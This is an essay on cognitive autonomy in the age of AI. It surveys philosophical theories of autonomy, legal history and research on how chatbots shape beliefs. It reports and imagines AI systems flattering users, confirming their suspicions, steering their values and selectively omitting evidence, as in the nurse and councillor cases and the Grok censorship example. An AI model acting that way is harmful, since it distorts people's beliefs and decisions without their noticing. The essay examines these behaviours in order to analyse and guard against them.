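# Preserving human cognitive autonomy in the presence of capable AI systems

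## Background: what cognitive autonomy is and why AI raises the question

Cognitive autonomy is a person's control over how they form their beliefs, values and decisions. Activists and legal scholars took up the subject in the early 2000s, when they were worried about compulsory drugs and devices that act on the brain. Cognitive autonomy now concerns anyone with a phone, because AI systems give fluent, well-argued advice on almost any topic, often drawing on more information than the person asking has.

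Someone quarrelling with their partner might ask a chatbot what to say, send its message word for word, regret it at once, and go back to complain that the message wasn't really them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to sort 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They describe a group of about fifty similar cases, in which people sent AI-drafted or AI-coached messages to lovers, relatives and former partners. Many of the senders regretted it, and some wished they had listened to their own intuition.

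Nobody forced these people to send the message, and they could read it before they did. But *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the final choice over whether to use an AI-made text does not by itself establish control over what the text does. A decision must meet some further condition to be the person's own, and it is surprisingly hard to say what that condition is.

A lack of regret does not show that someone has kept their autonomy. Sharma and colleagues also found people who took up conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed, and who ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most of them expressed continued belief and no regret. Autonomy also can't require working everything out alone, since a patient who asks a surgeon whether to have an operation, and follows the advice, has normally still made a decision. If the patient asks a chatbot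 instead and the advice is just as good, it is not obvious what has changed. A voter who asks a chatbot what each party would do about taxes seems to be in the patient's position, but one who asks which party to prefer has handed over more of the judgment.

### What the term covers

Cognitive autonomy is easy to confuse with freedom of action, privacy of thought, and being right. Freedom of action is about what a person may do, and someone can be free to act on a wish that someone else planted in them. Privacy of thought is about who can find out what a person thinks, and manipulation can produce a belief that stays completely secret. Being right is about whether a belief is true, and a person can reason their own way to a mistake or copy down a correct answer without forming a view.

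Not everyone draws the last distinction in the same place. Sharma and colleagues use a broader notion, situational empowerment, which a person loses to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are untrue to their own values, or their actions go against those values. Their example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might lead the resident to think the forest is scrubland, press them into ranking economic needs above the environment, or draft a public comment that misstates their position. All of these count as losses of empowerment. The scrubland error also bears on cognitive autonomy, but because the AI system led the resident into it. If the resident had misread a map on their own, they would be just as wrong, but the decision would still be theirs.

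Outside influence does not in itself threaten autonomy. The philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, whom Cavalli quotes in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, dismissed the idea of a mind free of all outside influence as "a philosophical fantasy". Cavalli also distinguishes autonomy from free will. Free will concerns whether causes determine what people do, while autonomy is the capacity to act on reasons one can call one's own. Scholars disagree about what makes a reason one's own, and the question has its own literature. One answer, from the policy institute Centre for Future Generations in *Why we turn to AI systems*, is that influence must work through processes the person could in principle notice, check against their own goals and contest, and must not exploit what the influencing system knows about the person's weaknesses.

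### Handing mental work to tools

People have always used outside aids to do mental work they would otherwise do themselves, a practice called cognitive offloading. Writing reduces how much we have to remember, calculators do arithmetic for us, and satellite navigation lets drivers follow a route without learning it. The Greek news site Dnews, in *Θα μας κάνει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη χαζούς*, traces the habit to early humans, who saved their limited mental effort for survival.

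People can lose skills they offload, such as recalling phone numbers. Whether the loss affects autonomy depends on the skill. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains GPS. That person is not disempowered, because they still choose where to go. In their view, losing a skill is disempowering only when people need it to see their situation accurately, to sense what matters to them, or to act on it.

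Most older aids stay on the harmless side of that line because they do only a narrow job. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that many people grant a calculator epistemic authority, meaning that they accept its result in place of their own working. It also discusses a washing machine that uses AI to predict when its cycle will end, a sort of testimony that the owner uses to plan the afternoon. A chatbot's answers, by contrast, may vary in how faithfully they represent the material behind them. They can also cover any subject, including those on which people most need to make up their own minds.

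A chatbot will also argue for its answers, whereas satellite navigation gives directions without defending them. The chatbot will address objections, and if the user pushes back, it will offer another argument or concede. Earlier aids supplied inputs and left the person to weigh the reasons. With a chatbot, that weighing can take place within the conversation, and the chatbot may supply most of the reasons.

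Unlike a calculator, a chatbot also adapts to whoever is using it. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, and Sharma and colleagues note that this can reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree or flatter at the expense of accuracy. In the conversations they judged likely to distort a user's beliefs, sycophantic agreement was the most common mechanism and outright fabrication was rare. Typically the user brought a suspicion, the chatbot confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation.

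The companies that make chatbots have interests of their own. Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, objects that AI agents and chatbots owe their users no duty of loyalty, of the kind a lawyer owes a client. Radsch's example is the Grok chatbot, which briefly censored unflattering mentions of Donald Trump and of Elon Musk, whose company makes it. Radsch's further claim that there are no clear restrictions on how companies may interfere with people's mental autonomy is too sweeping. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) cites recent statutes in California and New York and Chinese rules that forbid companies to engineer emotional dependence. These laws don't refute the narrower point about loyalty. Mapmakers have commercial interests too, but a driver misled by a map usually finds out, while a person misled by a chatbot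 may not.

People can hand work to AI to different degrees. Addy Osmani, an engineer at Anthropic whose account RBC-Ukraine relays in *ШІ краде здатність думати самостійно*, puts offloading at the mild end, where a person gives away routine tasks but keeps control of the result. At the next stage, people use the system's answers as inputs without analysing them. At the far end is cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and deliberation. Researchers at the Wharton business school coined that term, according to *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026).

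### How far AI already reaches into decisions

Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025, and its maker OpenAI put the total at 1.2 billion in September 2026. People use AI systems to draft emails and look up facts, but also to manage friendships and emotional distress. Some members of the UK House of Commons appear to use them for speeches.

Software has begun to make choices as well as suggest them. Radsch describes dating-app assistants that advise users whom to meet and supply the opening line, and AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with minimal human oversight and increasingly make choices for people and businesses. Constantin reports on Moot, an app in which five AI personas vote on a user's life decisions.

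The best available data on where AI use may affect cognitive autonomy come from Anthropic and cover one week of December 2025. Sharma and colleagues had an AI model grade each relevant conversation, from none to severe, for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Software development made up about 40 per cent of conversations, and fewer than 1 per cent of those were graded moderate or severe. The rate was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, and roughly 5 per cent each for health and for society and culture. So the quarrel, the medical choice and the vote all fall in the areas of highest risk. Severe cases were much rarer. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a service that handles 100 million conversations daily.

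These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem because they measure potential harm. The researchers could confirm an actual distorted action in only 0.018 per cent of conversations. That figure is probably too low, since it counts only users who showed the harm in the conversation itself, and someone who regrets a message may never return to the chatbot to mention it. The grading is also imprecise. The model came within one level of the human grade over 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels. The data does establish a worrying pattern across subjects, which is that people rely on the chatbot most when the question depends on their own values.

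AI systems now match or exceed specialists on a growing range of tasks, including argument. Radsch writes that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, can argue as well as the most persuasive humans. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide on a donation after a discussion with a chatbot or another person, or without advice. Participants rated the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and also more sycophantic. The chatbot shared more facts and justified its recommendations more often. However, donations did not differ between the groups. This single experiment on one kind of choice cannot show that people are hard to persuade, but it does show that finding an adviser convincing is different from doing what it recommends.

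### From drug law to chatbots

The older term in this debate is cognitive liberty, a proposed legal right to control one's own mental processes, including the right to alter them or refuse to have them altered. Sommaggio, Mazzocca and colleagues (2017) credit the idea to American civil rights activists, particularly Richard Glen Boire and Wrye Sententia, who ran the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics in Davis, California.

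Sententia set out the position in October 2002 before the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US president. The transcript of the Council's *Seventh Meeting* (2002) records two principles. As long as people do not endanger or harm others, they should not be forced to use drugs or mind technologies, and they should not face a ban or criminal charges for using them. Boire pursued the second principle that autumn in *John Stuart Mill and the Liberty of Inebriation*, an essay that reads Mill's *On Liberty* as an argument against the war on drugs, on the ground that what happens inside a person's mind is no business of the state until it harms somebody else.

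The first principle reached the US Supreme Court in the case of Charles Sell, a dentist charged with insurance fraud whom the government wanted to medicate by force so that he could stand trial. The Center supported Sell in a December 2002 brief, an excerpt of which appeared as Boire's *Forced Sanity* (2003). The court ruled six to three that the state may forcibly medicate a defendant for trial only "in limited circumstances" and only to further a crucial government objective, PsychiatryOnline reported. Other worries of the period were more speculative. A 2004 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Cognitive Liberty*, asked whether schools could turn away children who refuse Ritalin, and whether hypersonic advertising invades mental privacy.

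In these early cases the threat usually came from the state or from medicine, and it acted directly on the brain. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, shifted the focus to data. Its *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers on the manipulative capabilities* (2019) warned that personalised algorithmic persuasion, some of it below the level of awareness, may have significant effects on people's "cognitive autonomy". This was more than three years before ChatGPT, and the ministers were thinking of search rankings and targeted messages. After ChatGPT's release, the legal scholar Nita Farahany applied the older term, cognitive liberty, to chatbots. Her *Cultivating cognitive liberty in the age of generative AI* (2023) kept both parts of the 2002 position, a right to use technologies that change the brain and a right against interference, and called for new rights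 against mental manipulation.

Cognitive liberty is harder to apply to conversations with AI than to drugs, because a person can refuse a pill, but it is much less clear what it would mean to refuse the influence of a conversation one has chosen to have. The two halves of the right can also now conflict. Bye and Kuhlmann use cognitive liberty to criticise protective measures. They argue that when platforms and regulators treat a user's attachment to a chatbot as a mistake to be corrected, these institutions override that person's reading of their own experience without having earned the authority to do so.

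### Two families of response

Proposals for preserving cognitive autonomy divide roughly over what people need to stay in control of their own thinking if AI systems reason and argue better than most people. Some say people must match the AI systems, while others say certain conditions around people are enough.

An institutional safeguard is a law, rule, practice or design requirement that protects people's thinking by changing their surroundings rather than their brains. The Council of Europe's ministers asked member states for several, including legal guarantees against illegitimate interference, teaching in critical digital literacy and democratic oversight of algorithmic tools. Design can also help, for instance through prompts that make users examine AI advice before they accept it. Sharma and colleagues describe a working precedent in medicine. Doctors know far more than their patients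 and control what care they can get. The profession deals with that imbalance through ethical training and a duty to respect the patient's choice, without expecting patients to become doctors.

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention meant to raise a healthy person's mental abilities, whether by drugs, genes, devices or other means. Its appeal for preserving autonomy is that someone who can follow an argument has less need to take it on trust. Sententia's *Neuroethical Considerations* (2004) connected enhancement to the right to alter one's own mind, and presented cognitive liberty as a tool for assessing and encouraging technologies that improve human thinking. The boundary between enhancement and ordinary tools is blurred, and *AI as IA* (2025) treats using AI as a form of human enhancement. The most ambitious proposals would combine enhancement and AI through a brain–computer interface,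 a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Radsch notes that brain-reading wearables and implants are already coming on to the market.

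## The conditions for control over one's own thinking

Whether a law or a drug preserves people's control over their thinking depends on what that control consists of. For more than fifty years, philosophers have worked on the closely related question of what makes a person's desires and choices their own. Their theories mostly concern desires and whole lives, so they have to be extended somewhat to cover beliefs.

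Most theories of autonomy have two requirements, competence and authenticity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, substantively revised 2025), people govern themselves when they can act competently on desires and values that are in some sense their own. Competence includes rational thought, self-control, and freedom from disabling illness and systematic self-deception. Most of the dispute is about authenticity, or what makes desires and values one's own. According to the entry, the conditions shouldn't be too demanding, because autonomy protects adults from other people running their lives for their own good, and a theory on which most adults lack it is mistaken. People can also lack autonomy in one matter and keep it in the rest, like a smoker who can't quit.

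Two invented cases help to tell the theories apart. In the first, a nurse talks to an AI assistant about work most evenings for a year. At the start she thinks staying with her ward matters more than earning more. The assistant never says anything false, but it keeps bringing the conversation back to money. By the end of the year she thinks pay matters more, and she is glad she changed her mind. In the second, a town councillor has to vote on closing a library. He reads a brief that an AI assistant compiled, rejects two weak arguments, weighs the rest carefully and votes to close. Every sentence in the brief is true, but the brief omits a survey of who would lose most.

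### Endorsing one's own desires

The most influential theory comes from a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which lecture notes from Pomona College summarise. Frankfurt observes that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to win. When it does win, the addict's will is not free, because it is not the will the addict wants to have. Frankfurt contrasts the addict with a "wanton", who has no view about which desire should prevail. He later added that a person must endorse the desire wholeheartedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out that Frankfurt was explaining free will, and that writers on autonomy adopted his theory.

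The nurse easily passes Frankfurt's test because she wants more money, approves of wanting it and has no doubts. The councillor passes too, since he wants the evidence to move him and it does. His problem lies in the evidence, which the test doesn't examine because it only compares desires with one another.

Gerald Dworkin added a second requirement. On his theory, as Vice (1999) describes it in *Personal Autonomy*, a person must identify with their beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection, and no influence may make that process of identification "alien" to them. Dworkin called the second condition procedural independence. An objection to the nurse's case would naturally rest on this condition, but it doesn't settle the case, because it's unclear whether a year of pleasant conversation is alien in the way hypnosis plainly is. Vice argues that some people meet both conditions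 and clearly still lack autonomy. Dworkin later dropped the explicit demand for identification and required, among other things, the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire. The nurse has that capacity but has had no occasion to use it.

Identification is also ambiguous. If it means admitting that a desire is part of oneself, an addict can identify with a craving. If it means approving of the desire, then people's faults are not authentically theirs, which seems wrong.

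The deeper objection is that this view leads to a regress. If a desire is mine because I approve of it on reflection, the approval needs checking too, since manipulation can produce it as easily as the desire. If the check is another act of approval, it also needs checking, and so on without end. Defenders of the view usually stop the regress by adding conditions on how the reflection comes about.

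With an AI adviser, this theoretical puzzle becomes an ordinary risk. An assistant that argues for a value also supplies reasons for being glad to hold it. The nurse reflected in the same conversations that changed her mind, so her approval is weak evidence that the value is hers. Users' ratings are another reason to doubt such approval, since Sharma and colleagues found that people approved of conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm more often than of conversations in general.

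### How a value came about

If brainwashers copied one woman's values into another woman overnight, both would have the same desires the next morning and would approve of them equally. If autonomy depended only on a person's present state, the two would be equally autonomous. Few people can accept that, and philosophers including John Christman and Alfred Mele hold that autonomy depends partly on a person's history.

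Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* quotes the conditions that Christman proposed in 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. The lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the self-reflection must be at least minimally rational.

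The nurse never paid attention to how her values were changing, so whether the new value is her own depends on what she would have done had she seen the pattern. It is her own if she would have carried on unconcerned, but not if she would have told the assistant to drop the subject, however happy she is with the value now. This test improves on endorsement because it can detect a problem even when the person is content. It is also unusually easy to apply to a chatbot, because the nurse could reread the whole year of conversations, whereas nobody has a transcript of their upbringing.

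But she would read it with the values the conversations gave her. She might now find the assistant's persistence helpful, though she would have objected to it a year earlier. Christman's 1991 wording favours her earlier self because it concerns resistance while the desire was developing, but when the change is gradual, she has little to resist on any one evening. Christman's later version asks whether a person who reflected on how they acquired a trait would feel alienated from it, unable to fit it into an acceptable story of their life. That test relies on the judgement of the person who has already changed. Her judgement would be more reliable after some months away from the assistant, or after a talk with a colleague who knew her before.

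*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) applies the historical approach to people who make decisions with AI support. It distinguishes acting against one's values from having those values shift. A hiring manager who believes in fairness but uses a biased filter to cut 250 applicants to five or six has acted against values she still holds. When the values themselves shift, Buijsman and colleagues require at minimum that the person could in principle become aware of the change, because otherwise they can't judge whether it fits their most central commitments.

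Experiments suggest that people often don't notice when an AI system influences their opinions. Buijsman and colleagues cite one by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant biased for or against it. The writers tended to adopt the bias, both in their posts and in the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10 per cent detected it when it matched their existing view, and 30 per cent when it didn't. In another experiment, by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased system kept making more errors after the system was removed. These studies were short, and an opinion about social media is not a core value, so it remains a conjecture that years of use would shift deeper commitments. Buijsman and colleagues still think value change is a graver danger than the loss of skills. People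 can recover a skill, sometimes just by no longer using the system, but someone whose values have changed may have no unaffected values left by which to judge the new ones.

### Chosen information and missing options

The historical test applies to the councillor only if we extend it from desires to beliefs and ask whether he would have accepted his conclusion had he known how the assistant selected the material. A simpler complaint is that he has a false picture of what closing the library will do. Sharma and colleagues' definition of situational disempowerment covers this, because the councillor, like their resident who mistakes a forest for scrubland, has inaccurate beliefs but intact values. The nurse may have the opposite problem, a value judgment that is not true to her values. Sharma and colleagues define values as deep principles that guide a person across situations, and they hold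 that each person has to discover these for themselves. An assistant that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's therefore risks disempowering the user even when its developers mean well.

Their definition concerns outcomes, not capacities, so a person can count as having suffered a loss even if their abilities are untouched. The drawback is that it can miss dependence on an assistant. If the brief had included the survey, the councillor would have had accurate beliefs and cast a vote that fitted his values, so by this definition he would have lost nothing, even though he would have depended just as much on the assistant's selection.

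That dependence matters more on the theory of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who described the autonomous person as "part author of his own life". *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra, 2016) lists Raz's three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz illustrates the second with two people who would not be autonomous even if they reasoned perfectly: a man stuck in a pit, who can choose only among trivial things, and a hunted woman, who can think of nothing except staying alive.

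Options must also be real. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, imagines someone who deliberates over several possibilities, picks the best and then discovers that it was the only one available. They chose as they would have chosen anyway, but something was missing. The councillor would be in the same position if the brief had listed two alternatives to closure that the council could not have carried out. Wall also describes a person who gets whatever they would have chosen, because they would have chosen it, without ever choosing. Wall's example doesn't involve AI, but an assistant that predicted someone's wishes well enough and acted on them would produce this life. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, the person has no ground for complaint, since their beliefs may be accurate and everything done for them may fit their values, but on Wall's view they lack control over their life.

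More options are not always better. Wall compares some options to the Sirens' song because they lure people away from plans they care about. An assistant that will make any decision on request, at any hour, might be such an option.

Raz's third condition depends on the source of the influence. Coercion and manipulation subject one person's will to another's, so two people can face identical choices and only one have their autonomy invaded, because someone deliberately arranged that person's situation. The councillor would have been manipulated if a property developer had paid to keep the survey out of the brief, but merely unlucky if a search fault had missed it. AI systems often fall between these cases, because a habit of steering people towards money could emerge in training without anyone wanting it. Buijsman and colleagues note that some accounts of manipulation emphasise carelessness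 instead of intention. On such an account, a company that never checked for this habit could still be responsible for manipulating the nurse.

### Other people as part of autonomy

Some feminist philosophers objected that the ideal of self-determination glorifies a person who needs nobody. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders responded by making room for social ties in their accounts of it. Raz had already partly done this by arguing that a person can be an architect or a spouse only where shared institutions recognise those roles. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* presents his theory as deeply relational, perhaps more so than readers have appreciated.

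The modest relational claim, which hardly anyone denies, is that people learn to think for themselves from parents, teachers and friends. The strong claim is that standing in the right relations to others is part of what autonomy is, so a person could lose autonomy because their relationships changed, even if nothing changed in their head. Natalie Stoljar, Paul Benson and Marina Oshana defend versions of the strong claim, on which people who form their preferences under others' constraint are not autonomous even if they freely chose to be in that position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "autonomous" would then describe only ways of life the theorist approves of. Dworkin, by contrast, accepted that a person could autonomously choose to live at someone else's command.

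Some users in Sharma and colleagues' data called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. On the strong relational view, these users have given up their autonomy in those matters whether or not they are content, while on Dworkin's view they may not have. Sharma and colleagues do not treat submission as harmful in itself, because adults sometimes enter such relationships willingly. They ask whether it leads to distorted beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions against the person's values, and add that the danger is greater without informed consent or safeguards.

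Relational accounts also explain why needing advice is not a defect. A patient who relies on a surgeon can question the surgeon and get a second opinion, and if the operation goes wrong, the surgeon has to answer for it. The nurse's assistant offers much less of this. She can question it, but if it was her only confidant that year, she had nobody to contradict it. Benson adds that autonomous people must trust their own judgment enough to take responsibility for what they decide. An assistant that gave the nurse excellent advice while weakening her trust in her own judgment would leave her less autonomous.

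### Competence and authorship

The councillor weighs evidence well, but Buijsman and colleagues give a reason to think that he lacks part of the competence he needs. Using a tool skilfully includes knowing when to stop relying on it. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, a radiologist can see that a patient has failed to hold their breath and pause the scan, and pilots train for the warning lights in a cockpit. AI systems mostly lack such signals, and they can produce badly wrong outputs with high stated confidence. The councillor's brief, for example, gave no sign that it needed closer examination. When users can't tell which outputs to accept and which to examine, they lose what psychologists call metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking.

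This kind of competence is specific to a domain, and losing it in one domain may be worthwhile. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may have lost nothing important if the programmer and the assistant together produce better code. They think giving up control over decisions and values in exchange for better results is much worse.

Konigsberg's *Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026) sets more demanding conditions. The paper defines cognitive sovereignty as the capacity to keep "genuine authorship" over how one arrives at beliefs, judgments and conclusions, and divides it into three abilities. People must notice when a tool is doing their reasoning instead of supplying material for it, stay engaged with the evidence and the uncertainty, and be able to tell a conclusion they reached from one they absorbed and approved afterwards. The nurse probably lacks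 the third ability. The councillor largely meets the conditions because he worked through the brief himself, and the paper treats supplying information for a person to work through as harmless. An account written for conversational AI therefore misses one of the simplest ways an AI system can mislead, which is through the information it supplies.

Requiring people to be able to produce a conclusion from scratch before it counts as their own risks asking too much. Konigsberg describes a policy analyst who checks an AI-written position paper, finds it sound and approves it, but might not be able to construct the arguments herself. Most people who follow a textbook proof are in the same position, and under this requirement education would reduce their autonomy. Konigsberg partly concedes this, allowing that adopting an AI system's reasoning can be rational if the person can evaluate it, understands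 the system's limits and adopts it deliberately. The remaining requirement is awareness, which is more reasonable.

There is little direct evidence about whether people can tell which ideas are their own when they work with AI. Konigsberg relies on studies in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. Their scores rose by three points, but they overestimated their performance by four. Konigsberg takes this to show that they couldn't separate their own contribution from the AI's. But the studies measured how well people thought they had done, not which ideas they thought were theirs. Konigsberg acknowledges that nobody has yet developed a way to measure cognitive sovereignty, and that the people who have lost most of it may be the least able to notice.

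### If the tool is part of the mind

All of this assumes that the person and the tool are separate. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged that assumption in 1998 with the extended mind thesis. In a passage quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries, while Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. The underlying idea is the parity principle, which Wheeler treats as central to Clark's later defence. It holds that if we would call a process part of thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it that when it happens outside.

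If the thesis covers chatbots, then someone who reasons with one has gained a larger mind, and it is a mistake to describe the change as a loss. In an interview that Downes quotes, Clark predicts that people will "routinely extend our minds using various forms of more personalized A.I." Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, go further and argue that developers should design the person and the AI system as one thinking unit in which each constrains the other. They see the danger in unstructured delegation, rather than in the loss of skills itself. In such delegation, the AI takes over evaluation and people develop no new practices to keep using their own judgment.

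Konigsberg replies that a notebook stores what a person already believes, whereas a chatbot produces arguments its user never had, so the parity principle does not straightforwardly apply. This is unconvincing because building an argument in one's head is plainly thinking, so by the principle's own test a chatbot that builds arguments could count as part of its user's thinking. A better reply is that even if thinking with AI is real thinking, we can still ask whether the person can think without it. Someone who keeps a notebook usually still has a memory, but someone who always has a chatbot construct their arguments may lose the ability to construct them.

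A more basic difference between Otto's notebook and a chatbot is that Otto wrote the entries himself, so it is reasonable for him to trust them. He consults the notebook without hesitation and takes what it contains as true, which is part of why it counts as belonging to his mind. People who trust a chatbot in the same way accept things they never checked, which is very close to cognitive surrender. So the more completely a chatbot met this test for being part of someone's mind, the less control that person might have over what it contributed.

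The thesis therefore makes it more important who owns and controls the tool. If someone changed an address in Otto's notebook while he slept, they would have altered one of his beliefs. A company that retrains a chatbot may do something similar to everyone who has come to think with it. For this reason, Stronge's *The ethics of extension*, a 2026 essay for the Autonomy Institute, a British research organisation, uses the thesis to examine the place of large technology companies in people's lives. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024), which extends the idea to AI that writes and draws along with its user, lists unequal power over the generating system and loss of authenticity among the risks. New Scientist reports that Clark doesn't regard extending the mind as good or bad in itself, but worries about people's dependence on online services that might become unavailable.

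Owning a model would solve only some of these problems. A person who ran one on their own computer could stop a company from altering it or switching it off, but they would still get no signal when it was wrong, and it could shift their values without their noticing.

### Five working conditions

No single theory deals well with both the nurse and the councillor. Taken together, the theories suggest five conditions for control over a particular belief, value or decision:

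1. Competence: the person can understand, weigh and revise the reasons in the matter at hand, and can tell when a source needs checking.
2. Authenticity: the person would stand by the belief, value or decision if they knew how they came to have it.
3. Freedom from manipulation: the influences on the person did not work by getting around or exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning.
4. Real alternatives: the person has other options worth taking, and other sources to consult.
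5. The ability to disagree and withdraw: the person can reject the advice, or stop using the adviser, at a cost they can bear.

The nurse's difficulty is with authenticity and perhaps with manipulation. The councillor had no warning and no second source, so he falls short on competence and real alternatives. Only competence depends on a person's ability, and it doesn't require them to match the adviser, just as a patient needn't know as much as the surgeon. But if an AI system's reasons are too difficult for a person to weigh at all, the competence condition isn't met, even if the other four are.

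Almost no theorist rejects competence as a condition of autonomy, but they disagree about how much of autonomy it accounts for and how demanding it should be. Bernard Berofsky treats autonomy as little more than a set of competences, including the capacity to respond to reasons, and would drop authenticity as a separate requirement. Konigsberg would raise the standard of competence to include keeping the capacity to reason unaided. Defenders of the extended mind could lower it by assessing the person and the tool together. Frankfurt's theory excludes the historical test of authenticity because it considers only how a person's current desires relate to one another. Dworkin and Christman would accept some form of the test.

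The same feature of Frankfurt's theory means it has no separate condition of freedom from manipulation, because a manipulated person can be wholehearted. Raz would keep the condition but limit it to cases where one person's will is subjected to another's, which would exclude many harms that arise by accident in AI training. The wording above includes those harms, because an influence can exploit a weakness whether or not anyone planned it.

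Having real alternatives is the most disputed condition. Anyone who thinks autonomy depends only on a person's psychology would reject it, as would anyone who thinks a freely chosen life of obedience is still autonomous. Raz requires alternatives but thinks immoral options add nothing of value. Wall and *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* both find this claim about immoral options too strong, and Wall argues that some people can need access to bad options to have an adequate choice.

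Dworkin would also resist the last condition, since someone can autonomously commit themselves to following another's orders. Wall answers that autonomy is a continuing pattern of living, so a person can lose it by committing to too much, though ordinary promises and marriages fall well short of that. Defenders of the extended mind would see withdrawing from a well-integrated tool as a kind of injury, like taking away Otto's notebook, so they might prefer a right to keep the tool over a right to stop using it. The ability to disagree also depends on institutions. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a system that predicts whether patients who request opioids may be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises get labelled as overprescribers and can lose their licences or face prosecution, so a doctor may follow the system even when they can see that it is wrong about a patient.

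## Deferring to a system that reasons better than you do

A doctor who follows NarxCare while seeing that it is wrong about a patient has given up control under threat. It is harder to fault a doctor who freely follows a system because it makes fewer mistakes. That doctor is deferring, as everyone does, by accepting another's judgment in place of their own because it is more likely to be right. In *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, Brown argues that patients' dependence on experts is not in itself troubling for their autonomy, and worries more that doctors' expertise is often deficient. If that is the problem, a more reliable adviser would seem to solve it. Anyone who still wants people to think for themselves has to explain why people should accept the extra mistakes.

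### Authority as a service

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff thought authority incompatible with moral autonomy. To obey is to do what someone says "because he tells you to do it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority*, 2004), whereas self-governing people act on their own view of what is right. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) sets this claim against the reply of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do.

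*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) sets out two conditions for authority. People must do better by the reasons that already apply to them if they follow the authority than if they try to follow those reasons directly. Getting the matter right must also be more important than deciding for oneself. In Placani's example, a yacht club's board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who has no interest in the toys but wants a well-run club has good reason to go along with the ban. If making this choice herself were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might have no authority over her on it.

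Raz adds that the board's rule replaces the member's own reasons about water toys. She does not weigh the ban against her fondness for slides, because the board is supposed to have weighed such preferences already. This exclusion has limits. In the encyclopedia's example, a manager's instruction overrides an employee's view of the most efficient way to do a job, but it need not override the objection that the job is dangerous or immoral.

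An AI system that is better than a patient at spotting dangerous drug combinations easily meets Raz's conditions, because the patient already wants to avoid a bad reaction and few people care about working out drug interactions for themselves. But the nurse whose assistant kept returning to money has strong reason to decide for herself how much pay should matter in her life, even if she decides badly. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy* similarly distinguishes believing that vaccines are safe because an expert said so from accepting, on the same grounds, that the community matters more than the individual.

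### Deferring in belief

Raz was mainly concerned with action, but a chatbot mostly makes claims about what is true. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended his argument to belief. In her view, a genuine authority's judgment on a subject should replace a person's own reasons for believing one thing or another, rather than be weighed alongside them. Bye and Kuhlmann summarise her basis for this as conscientious self-trust, meaning that deference is rational only where the authority's judgment survives the person's own reflective appraisal. Deference therefore need not mean giving up one's judgment, since people who trust their own faculties may use them to identify someone more reliable.

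*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this view to AI under the name AI Preemptionism. The main argument for it is that if an adviser has a reliably better track record than you, mixing your own opinion into its answers will tend to make them worse.

Suppose a person answers yes/no questions and is right 70 per cent of the time. An AI system is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, so the AI does equally well on the questions the person gets right and the ones they get wrong. Out of 100 questions, both will on average be right on 63 (0.7 × 0.9) and both wrong on 3 (0.3 × 0.1). They disagree on the other 34. The AI is right on 27 of those, or about 79 per cent, and the person on 7. On average, a person who always sides with the AI gets 90 answers right, compared with 70 if they always keep their own answer and 80 if they toss a coin whenever they disagree.

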